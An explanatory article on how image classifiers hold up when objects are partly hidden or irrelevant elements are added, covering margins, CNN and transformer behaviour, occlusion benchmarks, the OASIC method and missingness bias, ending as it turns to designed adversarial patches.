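# Robustness of image classifiers to occlusion and added distractors

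## What do a covered part and an added element do to an image, and what would robustness to them mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a breed of dog, a model of car or a type of road sign. Its robustness to occlusion and added distractors is the extent to which that label stays correct when something hides part of the object (occlusion) or something irrelevant appears in the picture (a distractor). Neither is rare, and *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study of traffic sign recognition, notes that stickers on signs are a familiar sight in cities. The classifiers in that study performed very badly on signs with stickers.

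If someone sticks a smiling emoji on a 30 km/h sign, a driver can still read the sign as long as both digits show. In the image a classifier receives, the emoji hides the red, white or black pixels underneath and adds a yellow disc, two dark eyes and a curved line, which have nothing to do with speed limits. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, a method for recognising heavily covered cars, treat lost information and distracting patterns as the two root causes of failure under occlusion. The two causes call for different remedies. Gijzen and her co-authors argue that training on pictures with pieces missing mostly helps with the lost information and leaves much of the confusion from the occluder's own texture in place.

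### From pixels to a label

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax preserves the ranking of the classes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* gives the formula for top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class equals the true label. Only testing can show whether a model that outputs a top probability of 0.69 is right 69% of the time, though people often read that probability as confidence.

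How close an answer is to changing depends on the margin, the true class's logit minus that of its strongest rival. If the picture does show a chicken, the margin here is 1.2. Hiding part of the image or adding something to it can erase that margin. Covering the comb and beak might lower the chicken logit by 1.3, to 0.9, and cat would then win with a probability of only 0.42. If the bird were left whole and an added object raised the cat logit to 4.6, cat would win with a probability of 0.91. These shifts are invented, but they show why missing evidence tends to produce a low-confidence mistake while added evidence can produce a high-confidence one. This is only a tendency, because a blank surface can also produce a confident mistake. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) obtained wrong answers with confidence as high as 90% from plain black or white stickers in well-chosen spots on American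 street signs.

Most classifiers belong to one of two families, and an added element spreads through them differently. A convolutional network (CNN) builds up its features from small neighbouring areas. A typical layer slides a window of 3×3 pixels over the image and computes a number at each stop. One such layer cannot detect a pattern larger than its window, as *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) notes; larger patterns need larger windows or more layers. Two stacked layers take in 5×5 pixels, three take in 7×7. An emoji 16 pixels wide therefore disturbs a strip 18 wide in the first layer's output and 20 wide in the next, and its influence reaches the far side of the picture only in deeper layers. (Most real networks also shrink the grid as they go, which speeds this up.)

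A vision transformer (ViT) has no such delay. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square tiles, turned each tile into a list of numbers that also encodes its position, and passed these lists through layers of self-attention, in which every tile can draw on every other. An extra "classification token" gathers the information used for the final decision. A 64×64 image has sixteen tiles of 16×16 pixels. The emoji may replace exactly one tile or overlap four, and a single attention layer can spread its content to all sixteen. The network learns during training how much weight to give distant tiles, because it starts with almost no built-in information about which tiles are neighbours.

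The contrast between CNNs and transformers has limits. *Transformers*, a chapter in the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision*, presents transformers as a generalisation of CNNs, since both process an image in chunks and treat each chunk alike. In transformers, attention mixes information across the chunks. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, report that transformers have increasingly replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two. Many of the older occlusion results come from CNNs alone.

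### The altered image as a formula

One line of algebra describes the sign with its emoji:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the added content, and m is a mask the size of the image, with a 1 at each pixel the element covers and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The term (1 − m) ⊙ x is the original image with the covered pixels set to zero, and m ⊙ p is the added content that fills those pixels.

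Attackers and defenders of classifiers use the same equation with different letters. In the defence paper *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) let p be anything inside a rectangle of known size, placed anywhere in the image, and count any wrong answer on x′ as a failure. The definition in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) also requires the classifier to have classified the untouched image correctly, which keeps ordinary mistakes from inflating the patch's score.

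In the formula, keeping m fixed and changing p separates the two effects. Gijzen and her co-authors fill the region with a uniform grey of 127, the middle of the 0–255 scale. If a classifier names the sign correctly with a grey square on it but fails with an emoji in the same place, the emoji's content caused the failure. If it also fails with the grey square, the loss of the pixels underneath may be enough to explain the failure. This control is imperfect because a grey square has its own edges and colour, but it comes close to hiding part of the image without adding anything.

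The formula leaves out lighting. A real sticker shares the shadow, haze and motion blur of the sign it sits on, whereas a pasted one keeps its own brightness and crisp outline, and a classifier might react to that mismatch. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, therefore match each sticker's brightness and contrast to the photograph and blur it sideways before pasting, so p depends on x in their tests.

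### Three places for the same emoji

The salient region is the part of the image that carries the evidence for the label. It can be the whole object or only a few of its features, and it depends on the list of labels as much as on the object. Bayzidi and colleagues worked with a German collection of 43 sign classes, in which only the digit 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from the 20 and 80 signs. If the only labels were "speed limit" and "stop", the 3 would hardly matter. The stop sign's evidence is spread over the whole sign, because it has both its word and an octagonal outline that no other class in the collection shares. Everything outside the object (sky, pole, trees) is the surround.

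A saliency map, in the version that Bayzidi and colleagues use, records for each pixel how much a class's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It describes a particular network, unlike the salient region, which depends on the task. A network whose map is brightest on the pole is probably relying on the wrong part of the image.

What one may reasonably ask of a classifier depends on where the emoji lands.

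Covering the deciding features can destroy the evidence. If the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign is completely hidden, the image is equally consistent with 20, 30 and 80, and a classifier can be right only by luck or because one limit is more common than the others. It is unreasonable to expect an unchanged answer in that case, and it would be better for the classifier to assign a low probability to its top answer. If half of the 3 still shows, a person can often read it, so it is fair to expect the classifier's answer to stay the same.

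If the emoji is elsewhere on the sign, such as on the red rim, the digits remain legible and the classifier's answer should not change. If it does change, either the emoji's content caused the change or the classifier was relying on a part of the sign that doesn't determine the speed limit.

When the emoji is in the surround, it hides none of the sign, but it can still harm classification. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented printable patches that, placed anywhere in a classifier's field of view, make it output a class the attacker chose. The attack in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) searches over both content and position but confines the patch to the border of the image so that it covers no essential features. Such results cannot come from hiding the object. Researchers disagree about how much of the surround a classifier should ignore, because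 surroundings sometimes carry real evidence.

### Robust on average, or in the worst case

The formula gives a strict definition of robustness. Suppose the classifier f correctly labels an image x as y. Then f is robust on x, for a set M of masks and a set P of contents, if f(x′) = y for every m in M and every p in P. How demanding this definition is depends on M and P. If M includes a mask that covers the whole sign, for example, no classifier can meet it.

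Requiring a classifier to be correct under every change is also strict, and much of the literature requires it only for most changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, compare the two standards for noise, blur and bad weather. Average-case robustness is the expected accuracy when changes occur about as often as they do in the world, while worst-case robustness is the accuracy that remains when someone tailors a small change to the classifier.

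Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ enormously. A 16×16 emoji fits into a 64×64 image in 49 × 49 = 2,401 positions. Suppose that for every test image, a classifier gives the wrong answer at just 24 of these positions. Its average accuracy would be about 99% with the emoji placed at random, but its worst-case accuracy would be zero, because an opponent who can choose the position could always pick one of the 24. The average is therefore more relevant to someone worried about careless vandals, and the worst case to someone worried about sabotage.

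Worst cases are also hard to find. A computer can try 2,401 positions, but a 16×16 colour patch has 256 to the power of 768 possible contents. Searches try only a sample of the possibilities. Bayzidi and colleagues, for instance, try each sticker at 100 random positions and keep the most damaging, though an untested position may be worse. Accuracy under such a search is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better search may find more failures. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which there is a proof that the classifier's answer stays correct under every patch of a stated size.

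Hendrycks and Dietterich also distinguish between staying correct and giving the same answer. Their "flip probability" is the share of cases in which a small change to the image alters the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 signs right. After someone adds an emoji to each sign, 80 right answers become wrong, 30 wrong answers become right, and 15 wrong answers become different wrong answers. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 85%, but 12.5% of the answers have flipped. Conversely, a classifier that returned "stop" for every picture would never flip but would be useless, so the two measures should be considered together.

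### Measuring coverage, and what it misses

For hiding, the most informative measure is a curve of accuracy at each level of coverage. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) gives a clear example, though the task is to estimate which way an object faces, not to name it. A black rectangle covers a growing share of the box drawn around the object. Accuracy falls slowly until about half the box is covered, then steeply. It is 79.8% with nothing covered, 74.8% at about 40%, 70.8% at 50%, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%.

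Gijzen and her co-authors summarize such a curve by the area under it. Joining the five points above with straight lines gives an area equal to an average accuracy of about 66% over the range. This number is useful for ranking methods, but it hides the sharp drop, because a system that scored 66% at every level would get the same result. Accuracy on clean images also matters. A classifier that falls from 95% to 80% is still more accurate than one that falls from 82% to 79%, but it has lost five times as many percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore report a separate relative score that subtracts the error on clean images.

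Before comparing two curves, a reader needs to know what the percentages on the horizontal axis are measured against. For example, the earlier emoji, which is 16×16 pixels (256 in total), could be placed on a round sign with a radius of 28 pixels in a 64×64 crop.

| Share of what | Area in pixels | The emoji's share | Who measures this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole crop | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 6.25% | Gijzen and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues |
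| The box around the sign | 56 × 56 = 3,136 | 8.2% | *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* |
| The sign itself | π × 28² ≈ 2,463 | 10.4% | Bayzidi and colleagues, if the sticker lies wholly on the sign |

Only the last row is coverage in the strict sense, the share of the object's own area that is hidden. Bayzidi and colleagues actually divide the area where the sticker and sign overlap by the total area the two occupy together. When half the emoji sticker hangs over the sign's edge, this gives 4.9%, while true coverage is 5.2%. This small difference grows with the size of the overhang.

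None of these figures measures which part of the image is covered. Suppose the 3 on the sign fills a box 14 pixels wide and 20 high. If the emoji is centred on that digit, it hides 80% of the box, and the sign could be a 20 or an 80. If the emoji is at the bottom of the sign, it hides some blank white and a piece of the red rim, and both digits stay in full view. Coverage is 10.4% in both cases. Tests on sign classifiers have also found that placement matters more than area, so a coverage figure needs to be accompanied by the share of the deciding feature that is hidden, which is 80% in the first case and zero in the second.

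## How much of an object can be hidden before classifiers fail?

When an occluder hides part of an object, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pictures of 20, 30 and 80 km/h speed limit signs, and an occluder completely hides the first digit in 30% of them. An ideal observer, which always picks the most probable label given the visible pixels, labels the other 70% correctly and guesses right on a third of the occluded pictures, for an accuracy of 80%. If the occluder hides the digit in 60% of the pictures, the best possible accuracy falls to 60%.

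The general formula for this ceiling averages, over all altered images x′, the probability of the likeliest class y:

A* = E[ max over y of P(y | x′) ]

If the occluder gives no clue to the class, hiding more of the object can only lower the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, because an observer with the full picture could always ignore part of it. Suppose hiding the digit in 30% of the pictures lowers this maximum from 100% to 80%. A classifier that falls to 80% has then done as well as possible, while one that falls to 65% has lost 15 points it could have kept.

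Nobody can compute A* for photographs of everyday objects, so researchers measure human accuracy instead. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, call a model robust if its accuracy does not fall much faster than necessary, and they use human accuracy to estimate how much of the fall is necessary. Human accuracy is only a lower bound on A*, because an ideal observer would do at least as well as people. A model that is less accurate than people on the same images is therefore missing usable evidence, and even one that matches them may be able to improve.

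### How well people do

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, found that human subjects robustly recognised objects with less than 15% visible. Recognising occluded objects seems to take extra time. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* cites studies in which object-specific brain responses appeared 50–100 milliseconds later when the object was partly hidden. Flashing a noise pattern just after the picture, which is thought to interrupt this later processing, also harms recognition of occluded objects more than of fully visible ones. Human scores therefore depend on how long people are allowed to look.

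In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested people and three early CNNs on 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. Each vehicle had two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over it, and in 77% of the pictures these hid 60–80% of the vehicle. People had unlimited time and scored 93.3%. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16 scored 90–95% on the same pictures without the added objects, but 50.0%, 54.0% and 62.6% with them.

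The published human accuracy is probably too high. The 25 participants typed any name they liked for the object in a red box, and Zhu and colleagues discarded 5,359 of the 24,700 answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one. Counting all of those as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%, but that would be too harsh, because the participants didn't know the categories, whereas the networks chose among five labels. People lead VGG16, the best of the three CNNs, by 31 points on the published figures and by about 10 if every discarded answer counts as an error.

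### The IRUO benchmark

Kassaw and colleagues objected that this test was small, covered only vehicles, used unrealistic occluders and compared people with networks that were already dated. Their own benchmark, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, cropped from videos in which real objects block each other from view. Each image has one of three occlusion levels: none, up to half of the object hidden, or more than half. No individual object appears in both the training and the test images. Kassaw and colleagues took models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on unoccluded IRUO images only.

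To compare the models with people, Kassaw and colleagues drew 552 test images, eight per class at each level, after filtering out blurred and very small ones. Twenty observers labelled 200 images each, so about seven people saw each image. Observers answered broad questions first, such as whether the picture showed an animal, and then more specific ones, so that they did not have to memorise 23 classes. The researchers then excluded two observers who had done much worse than others on the same images. The table gives the share of correct answers for people and for three of the models.

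| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.947 | 0.862 | 0.800 |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 0.940 | 0.837 | 0.772 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.587 |
| CompositionalNet | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.440 |

The best model in the benchmark was Swin-B, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of images. ResNet-50 is a widely used CNN with 50 layers. CompositionalNet, a CNN-based model designed for partly hidden objects, came last at both levels of occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that it suits simpler datasets with fewer classes.

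Swin trails people by 2.5 points at the middle level and 2.8 at the highest. With 184 images per level, each gap is about five images, which is close to a tie. Kassaw and colleagues checked whether people had lost points on fine distinctions, such as parrots versus other birds, but merging such classes barely changed the gap. They conclude that the best models have limited room for improvement. The result shows that Swin is nearly as accurate as an average person on these images, but an ideal observer could be much more accurate than both.

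On the full test set of about 26,400 images, all 14 combinations of model and training method lose a similar amount of accuracy, 29 to 35 percentage points, between the unoccluded images and those with more than half of the object hidden. Swin with Mixup falls from 89.4% to 59.7%, ResNet-50 from 79.3% to 46.8%, and CompositionalNet from 66.7% to 32.1%. Kassaw and colleagues infer that none of the models has an advantage specific to occlusion, and that making a model better on ordinary pictures also makes it better on occluded ones. The losses differ more as proportions. Swin keeps 67% of its original accuracy, ResNet-50 59% and CompositionalNet 48%.

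### Do pasted occluders give the same answer as real ones?

Pasting a box onto a photograph takes much less work than finding and labeling thousands of objects behind real obstacles. To see whether artificial occlusion is good enough, Kassaw and colleagues covered parts of their unoccluded images with white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, zebra-striped boxes and cut-out objects. They ranked the 14 combinations under each of these five occluders and under real occlusion, then compared the six rankings with the Friedman test.

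The test treats each type of occluder as a judge who ranks the models from 1 to 14. If the judges ranked at random, each model's average rank would tend towards 7.5. The test statistic measures how far the averages spread out from there:

Q = 12n / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (r̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Here n is the number of judges (6), k is the number of models (14), and r̄ⱼ is the average rank of model j. Q is 0 if every model's average rank is 7.5, and 78 if all six rankings are identical. If the rankings were random, Q would exceed about 22 only 5% of the time. Kassaw and colleagues obtained Q values of 71.0 with up to half of the object hidden and 65.5 with more than half hidden, so the rankings agree closely.

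However, classifiers can rank similarly under real and artificial occlusion even when their accuracies differ greatly between the two. With up to half of the object hidden, real occluders reduce the accuracy of Swin with Mixup from 89.4% to 76.0%, while white boxes reduce it only to 88.2%. Some of this difference may come from the photographs themselves, because those with real occluders often show more crowded scenes than the clean ones to which boxes were added.

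Even when Q is high, an individual model's rank can also differ between types of occluder. The basic Vision Transformer ranks eighth of 14 when real occluders hide up to half of the object, but last with all five pasted kinds. Since five of the six rankings being compared come from pasted occluders, their agreement with each other can outweigh a disagreement with the ranking from real occluders.

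Zhu and colleagues added to AlexNet a Hopfield network, a type of memory that restores stored patterns from incomplete ones. This raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when uniform masks hid the vehicles, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% when real objects did. Gijzen and colleagues also found that the type of occluder mattered, as vegetation and rubble reduced accuracy more than plain grey ones. Pasted boxes are therefore useful for roughly ranking models, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose in the street or whether a particular fix will help.

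### Why transformers cope better with missing tiles

The idea that transformers handle occlusion well comes largely from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021). Its method, PatchDrop, divides a 224×224 image into 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels and blacks out some of them. With a random half of the tiles blacked out, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, still classified 70% of ImageNet's test images correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. With 90% of the image blacked out, the larger DeiT-B still scored 37%.

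Attention offers an explanation. In each attention layer, a tile receives a weighted average of the content of all tiles. The weights come from a softmax over scores that measure each tile's relevance, so a tile with a much lower score than the others contributes almost nothing. If 98 visible tiles each score 2 and 98 black tiles each score −2, the black tiles together get 1.8% of the weight, whereas with equal scores they would get half. The network has to learn such scores in training. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT-B's early layers attended to the whole picture, while its later layers concentrated on the visible tiles. With half of the tiles gone, the features that DeiT-B used for its final decision had a correlation of 0.77 with those for the intact image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50.

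A convolution applies the same filter weights everywhere, so black squares and their sharp edges continue to affect later layers. ResNet-50's score of 0.1% therefore reflects the effect of the squares as well as the missing information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how blacked-out regions bias a CNN's predictions. In an example that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces from that paper, ResNet-50 labels a flatworm with black squares over it a crossword puzzle, while a vision transformer keeps the right label or gives a reasonable alternative. A transformer can also leave the hidden tiles out of its input, whereas a CNN needs pixel values in their place.

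PatchDrop also suits transformers because its black squares line up exactly with the tiles they split an image into. On IRUO, which uses irregular real occluders, ResNet-50 still classified 46.8% of images correctly when more than half of the object was hidden, although it had only 23 classes to choose from.

Attention may not be necessary for robustness to occlusion. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered about a quarter of the picture with horizontal lines whose colours blended in with the object or the background. Transformers were far more robust than standard CNNs such as ResNet, but ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows features of transformer design but not attention, did about as well as the transformers. Comparisons that use ResNet-50 to represent all CNNs therefore probably exaggerate the difference between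 CNNs and transformers.

### Fences, leaves and rain

How much accuracy a classifier loses at a given level of coverage can depend heavily on how the occluder divides up the picture. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, on 18 types of military vehicle. They covered from 0% to 100% of each image with grey, in steps of 5%. One large transformer scored 81.0% on clean images. At about 80% coverage, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points, to roughly 59%, behind six broad vertical bars, but by 60.2 points, to roughly 21%, behind thin streaks that imitated rain. Coverage was measured over the whole image, so some of the grey fell on the background.

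Finely scattered occluders reduced CNN accuracy the most. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a CNN and a transformer that both scored 34.8% on clean images. They averaged each model's accuracy over all coverage levels and expressed it as a share of its clean score. When a grey area slid across the image from one side, the CNN kept 72.2% and the transformer 74.8%. With "snow", grey dots one to three pixels wide, the CNN kept 38.2% and the transformer 60.0%. The test set was small, with about 30 images per class, but a gap of nearly 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

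In the 2026 version of their paper, Kassaw and colleagues also report that "diffuse" occluders, such as fences and leaves with small gaps, are particularly harmful to CNNs. However, they compared only Swin with people, using images covered by solid grey boxes or by grey grids and lines. At high coverage, Swin nearly matched people on the boxes but fell well behind on the grids and lines.

A second experiment varied the size of the grey squares from 1 to 16 pixels while keeping the coverage the same. Swin trailed people by more with squares of 4 pixels or less than with squares of 8 or more. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that this is because small squares cover part of every tile. Suppose a checkerboard hides half of an image that a transformer cuts into tiles of 16×16 pixels. If the squares are 16 pixels wide and line up with the tiles, half of the tiles are untouched and attention can concentrate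 on them. If the squares are one pixel wide, every tile is half grey. Each of the two experiments had only five observers, who labelled 50 images each, so the exact size of the human advantage is uncertain.

However, in *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu varied the occluder from large chunks to fine "pepper noise" and found that a medium grain was hardest for both people and pretrained models. This can be consistent with the checkerboard result, because Lu measured accuracy itself, whereas Kassaw and colleagues measured the gap between Swin and people. People may recover more accuracy than models do as the grain becomes very fine.

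Classifiers also have trouble with fragments when there is no occluder. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) erased parts of the outlines of everyday objects and asked 50 people and more than 1,000 models to choose among 12 categories. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second but still reached 50% accuracy with 35% of the fragments left. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of fragments adds about 20 points to human accuracy, but only about 3 points for models used as they are and 6 for models given some extra training on fragmented pictures. Most models recognised the complete outlines, so the unfamiliar drawing style cannot explain all of the failure. The size of a model's training set predicted its score much better than its architecture did, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to human level.

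Combining the frames of a video can help a classifier recognise a moving object that is mostly hidden in each frame. Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, moved a cartoon ape behind a screen of random grey triangles that imitated foliage. Given a single frame, a CLIP transformer choosing among 24 labels failed once the triangles hid more than 30%, and at about 90% it was right only 2% of the time. The researchers then shifted each video's frames to keep the ape in one place and averaged them, using the shift that gave the averaged picture the most contrast. With no further training, the same classifier identified the ape in 70% of the averaged pictures at 90% coverage and in all of them at lower levels. In the densest videos, an average of 84% of the ape's pixels were visible in at least one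 frame, so an ideal observer could do better with the video than with any single frame. The ape results come from one flat drawing in steady motion, but the method also let the classifier recognise a person walking behind leaves in a real park.

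## What does an added element do beyond hiding what is under it?

Replacing an occluder with plain grey, the control introduced earlier, makes it possible to put numbers on hiding and distraction. Researchers can test a classifier on the same photographs clean, with this grey control, and with the real occluder in place. The total loss of accuracy A then splits into two parts:

A(clean) − A(occluder) = [A(clean) − A(grey)] + [A(grey) − A(occluder)]

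The drop from clean to grey measures hiding, and the further drop from grey to the real occluder measures distraction.

The results in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski et al., 2020) allow a rough version of this calculation, with white boxes instead of grey ones. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on unobstructed vehicles, then tested it on photographs of vehicles covered with white boxes or cut-out pictures of real objects. ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs was 99.1%.

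| Share of the vehicle hidden | Accuracy with white boxes | Accuracy with pasted objects | Loss from hiding (points) | Further loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 40–60% | 91.6% | 73.4% | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| 60–80% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 33.0 | 7.8 |

At low and medium coverage, most of the accuracy loss comes from what the occluder adds. This added loss is smaller at the highest coverage, probably because the classifier is already wrong a third of the time with plain white boxes, so it has fewer correct answers to lose.

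A patterned occluder does not always distract a classifier more than a plain one. With 40–60% of the vehicle covered, ResNet-50 scored 91.5% with boxes of random noise and 91.8% with textured boxes, about the same as with white ones. *Now You See Me* (2023) likewise found that CNNs tend to respond similarly to random, constant and image-based occluders. But with 60–80% covered, ResNeXt, a related network, scored 68.0% with white boxes and 51.2% with textured ones. The effect of a pattern therefore depends on the classifier and on how much of the object is still visible.

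The pasted objects had irregular outlines, unlike the boxes, so some of the 18.2 points may be due to shape. Thin grey streaks can impair classification far more than broad grey bars at the same coverage, so a fair grey control needs the same outline as the occluder it replaces.

Even with a perfect control, the two losses are not independent. The chicken in the earlier picture had a margin of 1.2 over "cat". Suppose a grey square lowers that margin to 0.4, and an object of the same shape also adds 0.6 to the cat logit, so "cat" wins. If the same object were beside the chicken and hid nothing, the margin would be 0.6 and the answer would stay correct. The formula counts this error as distraction, although both effects were needed to cause it.

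### OASIC: finding the occluder and greying it out

Gijzen and colleagues compared grey and real occluders under better-matched conditions. They used Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 types of car, and generated smooth, irregular masks that covered up to 90% of the image with either uniform grey or cut-outs of real foliage, smoke or rubble. Their classifier was based on DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on images without labels.

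When trained only on unoccluded cars, the classifier lost more accuracy to foliage and rubble than to grey or to smoke, which has less detail. Gijzen and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's final features. The maps highlighted the visible parts of the car under grey, but often highlighted the occluder instead under foliage and rubble. The few published examples are consistent with the accuracy results.

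The OASIC method tries to remove the distraction before classifying the car. It has to find the occluder without prior information about what it is, so it treats anything that doesn't look like part of a normal car photograph as an anomaly. AnomalyDINO, the tool it uses for this, stores DINOv2's features for one clean reference photograph of each type of car. It then scores every pixel of a test image from 0 to 1 on how poorly that region matches the stored features.

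OASIC has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as covered. For this it uses Otsu's method, which picks the threshold t that maximises

σ²(t) = ω₀(t) × ω₁(t) × [μ₀(t) − μ₁(t)]²

Here ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores of those two groups. The value is high when the threshold separates two sizeable groups with very different scores. OASIC paints only the pixels scoring above the threshold grey.

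OASIC also uses the average anomaly score over the whole image to estimate how severe the occlusion is. Gijzen and colleagues trained eleven versions of the classifier on images of cars, with grey covering a random share of each image. The maximum share was 0% for the first version, 10% for the second, and so on up to 100%. They noticed that each version did best on test images with coverage near its maximum, so OASIC picks the version whose maximum is closest to the estimated severity. For example, an image with an estimate of 57% goes to the version trained on 0–60%.

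OASIC gets worse at finding the occluder as coverage rises and the car becomes harder to recognise. At 20% coverage, a randomly chosen covered pixel has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen uncovered one about 94–96% of the time. At 80%, this falls to 76% for smoke, 67% for foliage and 58% for rubble, compared with 50% for guessing.

OASIC, which paints occluders grey, had an area under the accuracy curve 23.7 points higher than that of a classifier trained on clean cars and 18.5 points higher than that of one trained on cars covered with foliage. Training on foliage therefore added only 5.2 points. These gains are evidence that distraction is a separate cause of failure, because painting an occluder grey reveals nothing more of the car. An ideal observer would gain nothing from it, so a classifier that does gain must have been handling the occluder's pixels badly.

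Removing distraction accounts for only part of the 18.5 or 23.7 points, however. Gijzen and colleagues also tested grey masking with a single model trained on 0–90% coverage, and model selection without masking. They conclude that masking and model selection both contribute to the result. Model selection mainly helps with lost information, since it sends a mostly hidden car to a version that has learned to work from fragments. As a side benefit, masking makes test images look more like the training images, because every version except the 0% one was trained on cars partly covered in grey.

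### Is grey neutral?

One objection to a grey control is that a classifier may respond to the filler itself, as ResNet-50 did to the black squares on the flatworm. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* calls this "missingness bias". Blacking out a random half of each ImageNet picture shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important regions were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

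The results were much the same when the researchers filled the squares with the dataset's average colour, which is close to grey. The bias was smaller when the squares were very large or when they were filled with a blurred copy of the original pixels, although blurring leaves some of the hidden information in place.

When grey patches do harm of their own, the grey control overstates the loss from hiding and understates the loss from distraction by the same amount. This generally makes the evidence for distraction stronger. Suppose a classifier scores 95% on clean images, 60% on images with foliage, and 80% with grey in the same places, but would score 85% if the pixels could simply be absent. Using the grey control, the estimated losses are 15 points from hiding and 20 from distraction. The true figures are 10 and 25, because the grey itself caused five of the points counted as hiding.

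Some individual classes are exceptions. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans. Blacking out patches pushed its answers towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. A filler with that effect would raise accuracy on healthy patients and lower it on sick ones, so average accuracy could hide much of the problem.

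To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model gives each answer with and without masking:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after masking. If the split between "healthy" and "tumour" goes from 50/50 to 90/10, the bias is about 0.37. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero, even if the model's answers for individual images change.

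Sridhar and colleagues found that filling the patches with the average colour gave inconsistent results. A linear correction of the logits worked better. It was fitted so that the model's output on a masked image matched its output on the clean one, and it reduced the bias without changing the network. This suggests that much of the bias is a systematic shift towards certain classes. Such a correction could also make grey controls fairer, but with 1,000 classes it would have about a million parameters and could easily overfit.

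Leaving the covered tiles out of a transformer's input avoids the need for a filler. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a vision transformer with blacked-out pixels was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tiles reduced the bias further. Missingness bias is therefore probably a bigger problem for the ResNet-50 figures in the table above than for OASIC, which uses a transformer. In both cases, real content did more damage than a plain filler, even though the filler was imperfect, so the bias mainly affects the size of the two losses.

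### From ordinary objects to designed patches

Other studies used content chosen or designed for its effect on the classifier, whereas the foliage and rubble in these tests were not meant to mislead. The best-known of those other studies are several years old.

Adding an ordinary object can change a classifier's label to one that often goes with that object. *EmoCAM* (Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens, 2024) tested EmoNet, a CNN built on AlexNet (2012) that labels the emotion a picture evokes. The researchers had noticed that EmoNet's "Excitement" label often went with sports equipment, so they pasted a rugby ball over someone's head in a picture that EmoNet had labelled "Joy" with a probability of 92.9%. EmoNet labelled the edited picture "Excitement", with a probability of 66.1%.

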